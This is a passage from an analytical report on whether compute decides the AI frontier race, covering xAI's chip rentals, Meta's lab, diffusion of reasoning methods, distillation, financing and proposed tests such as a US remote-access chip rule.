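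OpenAI's lead could still widen in 2027. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, or $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's other longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. More than 40% of Anthropic's planned spending for that year would go to SpaceX, and either company can end the arrangement by the end of May. Google and the chip designer Broadcom are due to supply another 3.5 gigawatts, but deliveries don't start until 2027.

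Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's view of how much compute it needs. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Less than a year later, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also planned to set up its own data centres. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives a total of up to $750 billion from an earlier draft of the filing, but that includes up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Sums this large show that Anthropic expects a great many customers, but not that it thinks a bigger cluster would give it a better model than OpenAI's.

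### xAI: from builder to landlord

xAI got its reputation for having a lot of compute in 2024, when Musk's companies built the Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. From May 2026 SpaceX began renting that compute out. Press reports give different sums for the contracts, so the table uses the companies' filings.

| Contract | Monthly fee at full capacity | Runs until | Earliest possible end |
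|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | April and May 2027 (two agreements) |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | about the end of March 2027 |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the correct total for the original terms, but the amended agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) explains that this figure is a maximum, which the companies can reduce or cancel under certain conditions.

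Google's contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips. The New York Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). The $920 million in the table comes from SpaceX's filing, as reported in *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (Hürriyet Daily News).

*'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes another common claim, that SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting out AI compute. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the whole AI business's third-quarter revenue, which was 52% of SpaceX's total but included whatever Grok earned. The claim should become true once both contracts reach their full rates, which total about $12 billion a quarter.

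On 23 November The New York Times reported that Musk had told employees SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI and could earn more by renting out its compute than by using all of it for its own products. In August he had briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also warned that he might fire anyone who wasted chips. These details come from 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) also covers the episode.

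### Was xAI ever rich in compute?

xAI had the least total compute of the five developers at the end of both 2024 and 2025, so its position is consistent with the parity explanation.

Epoch AI's speculative estimates give Grok 4 more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which was also released in the summer of 2025. If ten times the compute is worth 13 ECI points, as the decisiveness thesis predicts, Grok 4 should have scored about 11 points higher than GPT-5. It scored almost three points lower. On these figures, OpenAI must have got about twelve times as much out of each operation as xAI did.

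If models vary as much as Mertens and colleagues found, a difference at least that large would appear in about a quarter of comparisons between otherwise equal developers. OpenAI also had far more compute for the experiments that come before a training run, which may explain some of its efficiency. Still, the largest known training run of its time did not produce the best model.

xAI's progress over the following months is harder to square with the decisiveness thesis. Its total compute tripled during 2025. At that rate its best score should have risen by about five ECI points between July 2025 and April 2026, even if its methods had not improved at all. It rose by less than two. One possible reason is that xAI didn't put the new chips into a bigger model. It has tended to sell cheap models, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute went into Grok 4.3.

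xAI also wasn't using all its chips. Less than half of Colossus's capacity was in use in 2025, according to the Times report, and several executives urged Musk to rent out the rest. He refused until April 2026, when Anthropic approached him. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them were idle at the end of 2025, xAI was using at most 480,000 in total, and OpenAI had closer to 3.6 times as much working compute.

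xAI's idle chips make it less convincing that a lack of compute held the company back. If xAI had been short of compute in the way Anthropic was, it would have used those chips. It seems to have lacked something else, such as good ideas to test or engineers who could run large clusters reliably.

SpaceX also put some of its effort into products that do little for a general capability score. In September 2026 it closed a project that offered animated AI girlfriends, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. It also moved Tesla engineers off a project to train AI office workers and onto Grok's core model and coding.

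The rentals are consistent with both compute irrelevance and the decisiveness thesis. A company that is losing a race decided it could spare the chips, which may suggest that compute is irrelevant. But renting them out also makes sense if compute is decisive, because a chip adds less effective compute when an inefficient developer runs it. If Anthropic can get twice as much from a chip as xAI can, it can pay more than the chip is worth to xAI. Musk told staff that what matters most is how much money each chip earns, and renting makes sense by that standard under either explanation.

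The buyers' reasons for renting compute also don't show which explanation is right. Anthropic used the SpaceX deal to raise its customers' usage limits. Google said it needed "bridge capacity" for its business product, Gemini Enterprise. High rents show that customers want a lot of AI, which is consistent with both explanations.

xAI was already eight months behind on the ECI in April 2026, before it rented anything to Anthropic, so the rentals can't have caused that lag, though they could contribute to later ones. SpaceX said in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out part of the site.

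The October terms may leave xAI with much less compute than earlier estimates suggest. They add about $1.85 billion a month to what Anthropic pays. At Google's price per chip, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or 560,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are as powerful as Google's. xAI would then have about 0.9 million of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents it could have had in early 2027, compared with more than 5 million for OpenAI.

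A gap of more than fivefold would be the largest yet among the five, and would raise xAI's predicted lag from five months to about eight. This estimate is rough because SpaceX may supply some of the chips from other sites. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on its AI business in the third quarter and plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas.

xAI failed to turn one very large training run into the best model, and it left a lot of capacity unused. But it never had the most compute overall, and its weak position in late 2026 is partly a result of renting its chips to the companies it was trying to catch.

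### Meta's chips and Meta's lab

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 10% of the world's total. Yet its models Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Wonder in October were each about four months behind the leader when they came out.

Much of that hardware was never available to the people building these models. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Meta Superintelligence Labs has about a million H100-equivalents, which gives a predicted lag of a little under three months.

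The split is partly a guess, and the most generous assumption is that the lab could have used every chip Meta had running, including those that served advertisements. The lab would then have had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what OpenAI had. A shortage of compute could not explain Meta's lag in that case, but Meta would have had no compute advantage either. A four-month lag would mean that Meta got about 44% as much as OpenAI out of each chip. With Epoch's estimate of the split, the figure is nearly 80%.

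Turning chips into a model also takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, although it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. A developer then has to run experiments, train the model and test it. A model released in April 2026 could easily depend mostly on chips that were working in the second half of 2025.

This delay makes little difference to the comparison for Muse Spark. OpenAI had about 1.6 times as much compute as Meta's lab at the beginning of 2025 and 1.8 times as much at the end, since both expanded about fourfold during the year. The predicted lag is between two and three months whichever date we use. The difference between that prediction and four months is much smaller than the uncertainty in Muse Spark's score.

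The delay matters more for Muse Wonder because Meta was changing how it used its compute. In mid-2025 Meta began a drive to hire researchers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered huge pay packages and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also signed large deals to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, starting late in the year.

If Zuckerberg kept his promise, the lab's compute may have grown much faster than OpenAI's in 2026, but most of the new chips would have arrived too late to help Muse Spark much. They could have helped Muse Wonder, but without an estimate of the lab's compute in the first half of 2026, we can't tell whether Meta made poor use of a lot of compute or reasonable use of less. Either way, it would be a mistake to divide Muse Wonder's score by the number of chips Meta owned in October.

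Meta was buying more chips to raise its compute and hiring better researchers to raise its algorithmic efficiency. It had been one of the largest buyers of AI chips for years, so its willingness to pay so much for people suggests that it didn't think chips were its main problem. New staff need time to learn or replace the company's systems before their ideas show up in a model. The lag didn't shrink between April and October, but two releases are too few to show whether the money was well spent.

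### Three small gaps

Putting the three comparisons with OpenAI together gives a sense of how little they prove. In November 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, while xAI and Meta were behind. If compute counts fully, the compute figures for the end of 2025 give these results probabilities of 42%, 69% and 61%. If it is irrelevant, each has a probability of 50%. Multiplying them gives

(0.42 × 0.69 × 0.61) / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4

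or 1.4 to 1 in favour of the decisiveness thesis. Even that is too precise, because OpenAI appears in all three comparisons and the compute figures were almost a year old by then.

These cases show that chips alone are not enough to put a developer in the lead. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic but lost its lead, xAI trained Grok 4 on far more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5 but got a weaker model, and Meta did not take the lead despite its huge stock of chips. But the cases don't show that a developer can do without chips. Even xAI, which had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025, had about 620,000 H100-equivalents, well over what OpenAI had a year earlier.

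## How ideas, staff, model outputs and money keep rivals close

AI developers read their rivals' papers, hire their rivals' staff, train on the outputs of their rivals' models and, in some cases, rent their rivals' chips. These connections can keep developers close whether or not compute is decisive. They also distort any comparison of compute with capability, in different directions.

### How reasoning models spread

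On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, and released an early version. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. But it didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage.

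Rivals caught up quickly anyway. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's announcement, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek published results for R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, so o1 was probably somewhat better overall. By the end of March, Anthropic had roughly matched o1 and Google had passed it.

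Meta was much slower. It had no reasoning model until April 2026, 19 months after o1 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). DeepSeek's method was public for 15 of those months, and Meta had plenty of chips. Publishing a method is evidently not enough to spread it, even to a rich company.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out that method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with a model that could already predict text and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer got a score:

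score = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training then made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. After 10,400 rounds, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, even though nobody had written solutions for the model to imitate. DeepSeek then trained the model further to make its reasoning readable and to improve other skills.

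Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. The figure for o1 is a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that reasoning training added little. The figure for R1 is firmer. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the base model needed

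6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch estimated that reasoning training added roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the model generated about 500 million answers during training. The settings in a later version of DeepSeek's paper imply only about 5 million answers, so this stage probably took far less compute. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. That can't include the base model, which cost about $5 million.

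A developer that already had a good base model could therefore add reasoning for very little once it knew how. But nearly all of the tenfold difference between o1 and R1 comes from their base models, so it doesn't measure what DeepSeek saved by following OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o and used several methods that DeepSeek had developed itself. Epoch thought DeepSeek was still about six months behind the American leaders in efficiency. If so, either o1 took less compute than guessed or R1 was further behind o1 than the benchmarks show.

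### What papers, staff and a rival's success can teach

When OpenAI released o1, rivals had only hints about the method, but they knew that it worked. Before that, reasoning was one of many research ideas that might have failed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. It also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic took another five months to release a product.

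Biology offers a better-documented case. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its system AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew the main features of the design but not the details. Within seven months a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold, which Epoch estimates used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and a ten-point gap can matter a great deal at the frontier.

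Staff hired from a rival can supply details that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. Meta reportedly offered researchers at rival labs packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. SpaceX paid $60 billion for the coding company Cursor in August 2026. Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026) describes a report that Musk told the new staff he had bought the company to catch up. Companies find it hard to stop rivals from gaining knowledge through hiring. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that a former xAI engineer had allegedly taken, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced him to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

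Meta's new team rebuilt its training methods in nine months. Meta says that Muse Spark needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, needed for the same capability. This is limited evidence for the value of hiring, because Llama 4 was widely considered disappointing, and Meta later admitted to using special versions of it to improve its benchmark scores. Meta only kept pace with the industry if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch's central estimate, but far outpaced it if efficiency grows threefold.

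### How much copying can save

Copying saves most when a company spends a lot on finding out what works. Suppose the final training run takes a share f of the leader's research compute, and a follower has to repeat only a fraction q of the rest. The follower can then build the same model with

f + q × (1 − f)

of the leader's research compute. For OpenAI in 2024, f was about 0.1. A follower that skipped every experiment would need a tenth as much, but one that still had to do half of them would need 55%.

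In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked this against the accounts of two Chinese developers. For every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent about $9.40 on other research compute. Zhipu spent $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If the whole difference is due to copying, then copying let Zhipu get about 1.3 times as much final training as OpenAI from the same research budget, and MiniMax about 2.4 times as much.

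Even MiniMax's figure may be too high, because about 40% of its final training went into a video model. Removing that model brings the figure much closer to Zhipu's, but this overcorrects because the video experiments stay in the total. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, though no company in their data came close to skipping all the experiments.

A follower also needs time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a new model, which might take three months. The leader keeps improving in the meantime.

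Copying also helps the leaders, who read the academic literature. DeepSeek's papers are as useful to OpenAI as to anyone. Researchers move both to and from the leaders, but the richest developers can usually outbid the others. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices in China. Some methods also save a larger proportion of compute in bigger training runs, so a leader can gain more from an idea than the company that published it.

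Diffusion therefore lowers every developer's costs, and it helps followers catch up only to the extent that it lowers their costs more than the leader's. This larger saving makes compute look less important than it is, because a follower's model depends partly on experiments someone else paid for.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation gives followers a more lopsided advantage. It works roughly like this:

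1. The follower collects a large set of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce answers like those that remain.

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. The stronger model's owner can see those probabilities, but a customer normally sees only the finished text. Most arguments about distillation between companies concern training on that text.

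Reinforcement learning is inefficient at first if a model almost never solves a problem, because there are few successes to reward. Training the model on a stronger model's worked solutions gives it a much better start and can save a lot of trial and error. OpenAI made this kind of imitation harder by hiding o1's raw reasoning, since the steps are more useful to an imitator than the final answer.

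Distillation can require very little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. Those examples contain around 4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The table gives results from Epoch AI on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
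|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student lost seven points in mathematics and nine in science, and the smallest did little better in science than guessing.

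Epoch estimated how much compute distillation saves by comparing the distilled Qwen models with models that learned without a teacher. The distilled models reached the same GPQA score with several times less pre-training compute, and the same score on an easier mathematics test with at least hundreds of times less. The saving varies so much between tests that neither figure is a good guide to general ability.

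Epoch also considered Olmo 3, an open model that beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI also distils small models from its own large ones. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only 56% of the time. The Olmo comparison measures savings in training text, while the GPT-5 comparison measures savings in model size. OpenAI also has access to its own models' probabilities, which an outsider doesn't.

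Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A small model can absorb only so much, and Epoch worries that distilled models do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Followers also still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, and a leader can withhold its best models from them.

This guess fits the measured lags fairly well. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lag formula puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute 11 months behind. If distillation is worth a factor of three in compute, the lag falls to about six months, and a factor of five cuts it to just over three months. The best open-weight models were four to six months behind on the ECI in early 2026. Distillation at the level Epoch guesses could therefore explain their position even if the decisiveness thesis is correct.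 But irrelevance predicts a similar lag, so the fit doesn't show that distillation was the cause.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It says MiniMax alone had more than 13 million exchanges with the model. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for its own distilled models.

At least one of the five American leaders has also distilled a rival's models, and a second reportedly has. Musk admitted in court on 30 April that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Meta used open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train the model that became Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*. Even with this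 help, both companies were months behind in April 2026, so their own methods may have been weaker than their lags suggest.

Model outputs can also spread unintentionally. Guo and colleagues say they put no synthetic data into DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

All this makes training compute a misleading measure for followers. The figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Smaller developers probably distil more, and if they do, comparisons between developers will understate how much capability rises with compute. That bias favours the irrelevance explanation.

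Epoch concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It admits that the evidence is limited, and a few months later Moonshot's best public model briefly ranked above Google's and Meta's on one index. But a several-fold saving is far from making compute irrelevant. A follower that gets a fivefold saving from a leader's models still depends on a leader having paid to develop them.

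### Money follows good models

A popular model brings in revenue, revenue attracts investors and lenders, and the money buys compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), for example, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It reached about $9 billion by the end of that year and more than $47 billion by May 2026.

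Investors followed the customers. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and its finance chief said the money would help it serve demand and "stay at the research frontier" (Wealth Professional, *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*). By October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

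Lenders committed money even earlier. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for new infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly all of that sum to loans. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites. They agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply, so they were betting on its future sales.

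Anthropic's suppliers reduced the risk to lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google similarly backed the data centres' rent. It earns money when others use its chips, so it helped a direct competitor get compute. SpaceX did something similar by renting out its own chips.

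This loop makes compute partly an effect of model quality. A simple model shows why that is a problem for anyone trying to measure what compute does. Let x be the logarithm of a developer's compute and y its capability on a similar scale, and suppose that

y = βx + u

x = γy + v

Here β is the true effect of compute on capability, and γ is how strongly capability attracts compute. The terms u and v stand for everything else, such as talented staff or a rich parent company. If u and v are independent and vary equally, a straight line fitted to many developers has the slope

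(β + γ) / (1 + γ²)

If compute has no effect on capability (β = 0) and γ is 0.5, the fitted slope is still 0.4, so compute appears to matter. If β is 1, with the same γ, the slope is 1.2. The fitted slope is larger than the true effect of compute whenever β × γ is less than 1. Measuring compute a year before capability helps, but a company that was already good two years ago may have both more compute now and better models later.

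The loop is weaker for some developers than for others. Google and Meta can buy chips with advertising revenue, and Musk could raise money for xAI before Grok had many customers. Because their compute depends less on how good their models are, these companies provide a cleaner test of compute's effect, though three companies are far too few for a reliable answer.

### Customers use up chips

The blogger benn argues in *Leaderbored* that the company with the best model attracts so many customers that it has to move chips from training to serving them. Its rivals have fewer customers, so they can put more of their chips into the next model and overtake it. The customers then switch to the new leader, and the cycle repeats.

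OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a large share of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving, or about 60% and 40%, according to Epoch AI figures based on press reports. Reasoning models make serving more expensive because they write more text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much when it reasons at length (Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*).

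Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026 and had to limit its customers' usage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours. When Anthropic capped usage at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Dario Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers than buy too much compute and risk bankruptcy.

A follower can offset a substantial gap in total compute by using a larger share of its compute for research. If the leader puts 30% of its compute into research and the follower puts in 70%, the two have equal research compute when the leader's total is 2.3 times the follower's. That would offset most of the gap between OpenAI and xAI, but not a tenfold gap. Anyone who compares only total compute will then wrongly conclude that the leader's extra chips had no effect.

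The events of 2026 only partly fit benn's cycle. OpenAI took the lead in April while Anthropic was struggling to serve its customers, as the theory predicts. But Anthropic, despite enormous growth in its sales, had overtaken OpenAI by the autumn. One reason may be that total compute was growing fast. If a company's compute quadruples while the share used for research falls from 60% to 40%, its research compute still grows 2.7-fold.

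Timing may explain why success can hurt a developer at first and help it later. New customers can arrive within weeks, while the chips in Anthropic's big loan deal arrive in about 16 stages over more than a year. Anthropic shortened the wait by renting finished data centres from SpaceX.

### What would happen without each process

The estimates below use the lag formula, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year. They are rough, and each assumes that nothing else changes.

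| Process | Who gains most | Likely effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Copying ideas and hiring staff | Followers, though leaders gain too | A developer that fell to half the leader's efficiency would lose 3 months, and one that fell to a quarter would lose 7 |
| Distillation | Followers | If it is worth a factor of three, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 11 months behind instead of 6 |
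| Revenue and finance | Whoever has the most popular models | If Anthropic's compute spending had stayed at its 2025 share of OpenAI's, its predicted lag would be 4 months instead of 1 |
| Serving customers | Developers with fewer customers | OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic in research compute would be 1.5 times instead of 1.2, and the predicted lag 2 months instead of 1 |

Revenue usually favours the leader, since the best model earns the most. In 2026 it helped keep the race close because the company winning customers fastest had started with less compute than OpenAI. If OpenAI had won those customers, the revenue would have widened its lead in compute.

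A leader could keep its best model for its own researchers. Rivals would then have no outputs to distill and might not learn what was possible, and the leader would not spend compute serving the model to customers. But it would also give up the revenue from that model and have to pay for its chips some other way. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing about fourfold a year, its $131 billion would cover a little over a year of compute with no revenue.

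## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A useful test would either change how much compute developers have or make it harder for them to copy one another, while holding the other factor constant. Nobody can run that experiment on companies this large, but several current events come fairly close.

The table's decisiveness column assumes that copying helps followers little. The diffusion column assumes that compute matters but copying offsets much of the difference.

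| Test | Decisiveness thesis | Irrelevance explanation | Diffusion explanation | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader has at least four times a rival's usable compute for a year | Rival about 7 months behind | No change in the lag | Rival 1 to 3 months behind | Far off for OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly about to start for OpenAI and xAI |
| Someone outside the race cuts a developer's compute | Halving it adds about 3 months to the lag | Little change | Less than 3 months while copying continues | A US rule took effect on 19 November, with 90 days' grace for existing services |
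| A developer with several times less compute leads for a year | Very unlikely | Should happen sooner or later | Unlikely, since copying doesn't put anyone in front | Has not happened |
| Copying becomes harder | Little change | Little change | Followers that relied on it fall several months further back | Under way, with one Chinese model reportedly late |
| AI does more of the research | Leads grow even if compute ratios don't | Everyone may speed up, but leads don't follow compute | Leads stay short because discoveries leak | Research has sped up at Anthropic, but nobody has compared developers with different amounts of compute |

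### A fourfold gap that lasts

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute is ln 4 / ln 12 years behind under the lag formula, or just under seven months. That is a gap of about eight points on the ECI. If copying lets that developer get two or three times as much from its chips, it would be one and a half to three months behind.

A weak effect of compute would produce a similar lag, about two and a half months if compute counts for only a fifth as much. A long lag would therefore support the decisiveness thesis, but a short one would not distinguish diffusion from irrelevance.

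OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to provide this test soon. OpenAI forecasts that it will have only 1.5 to 1.7 times Anthropic's power at the end of 2027. Even if OpenAI's compute then quadrupled every year while Anthropic's tripled, the ratio would not reach four until about 2031. At present, Anthropic's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. Differences in access to financing probably won't create the gap either. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the lenders behind Anthropic's chip deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for developers including both Anthropic and OpenAI.

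OpenAI and xAI are a better pair to compare. OpenAI may have 3.5 times xAI's compute by the end of 2026, and more than five times if SpaceX's rentals take as many chips as the prices suggest. A fair test would require OpenAI to have at least four times xAI's usable compute at the end of both 2026 and 2027, excluding chips that either lab has rented out or left idle. If xAI then trailed OpenAI on the ECI by an average of six months or more during 2028, that would support the view that compute is decisive. An average lag of under three months would count against it. Models take time to train, so it would be too early to judge the result before the middle of 2028.

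SpaceX rented out chips partly because xAI was already behind, so the most likely mistake is to blame xAI's lag on a lack of chips. A compute gap would be better evidence if it opened for a reason unrelated to model quality, such as a supplier failing to deliver.

### When spare chips run out

Rough parity has been easy to maintain partly because the leaders could grow by outbidding cloud customers and smaller developers for chips, without taking them from one another. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading labs together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20%.

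Epoch illustrates how long the two companies can keep increasing their compute faster than the world does. In its example, they start with 20% of world compute between them and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the chip industry does.

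OpenAI's published plans imply that spare compute will run out more slowly. Epoch interprets OpenAI's forecast for 2027 as power growing about 2.5-fold a year. If better chips also provide a third more compute per unit of power each year, as they did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grows about 3.3-fold a year and reaches roughly 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock triples every year, OpenAI's share rises only from 9% to 11%. But Dean forecast in 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, which would make OpenAI's share 19%. How soon the spare compute runs out therefore depends at least as much on chip factories as on the labs.

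Epoch calculates that once the spare chips are gone, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Scarcity could end parity because one company's gain would become another's loss. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 40% of world compute, moving ten percentage points from one to the other would produce a ratio of 1.7. A fourfold gap would require a much larger transfer of 24 points, leaving them with 64% and 16%. A large supplier such as Google could cause part of that shift, since it supplies Anthropic with chips that it also needs for Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than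 OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025.

Scarcity might instead preserve parity between the top two developers while limiting everyone else's compute. Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer would then have a quarter of the leaders' compute.

### Compute cut from outside

A government restriction on a developer's chips comes closer to an experiment, because the developer didn't choose to have less compute. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The rule's stated purpose is to stop customers from using such arrangements to get around existing export restrictions (BIS, 2026).

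According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

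"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could train Moonshot's Kimi K2 in just under four months, but would need nearly seven years to train GPT-5. Connected data centres count as one, but a developer might still rent small amounts from several unconnected sites. That would suit running experiments and answering customers' requests better than one big training run.

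Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to reach a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model needs a fixed amount of compute, overseas data centres supply at least half of Moonshot's compute. The decisiveness thesis then predicts that losing them would increase Moonshot's lag by at least ln 2 / ln 12 years, or a little over three months.

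Moonshot's expectation is weak evidence that compute matters, since the company apparently thinks chips limit how quickly it can release models. But the sources are anonymous, and the forecast covers only the timing of releases. A company that released models half as often could still be just as close to the frontier at each release.

The average lag depends partly on how often developers release models. A developer's newest model is on average three months old with releases every six months, and six months old with releases every year. Moving from the first schedule to the second would therefore raise the average lag by three months even if the lag on release day didn't change. Comparing lags on release day avoids this problem. A rise of at least three months in that lag, sustained over two major releases, would favour decisiveness. Chinese models that appear before the middle of 2027 will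 mostly reflect compute their developers had before the rule took full effect, so an answer is unlikely before 2028.

Several other things are changing at the same time:

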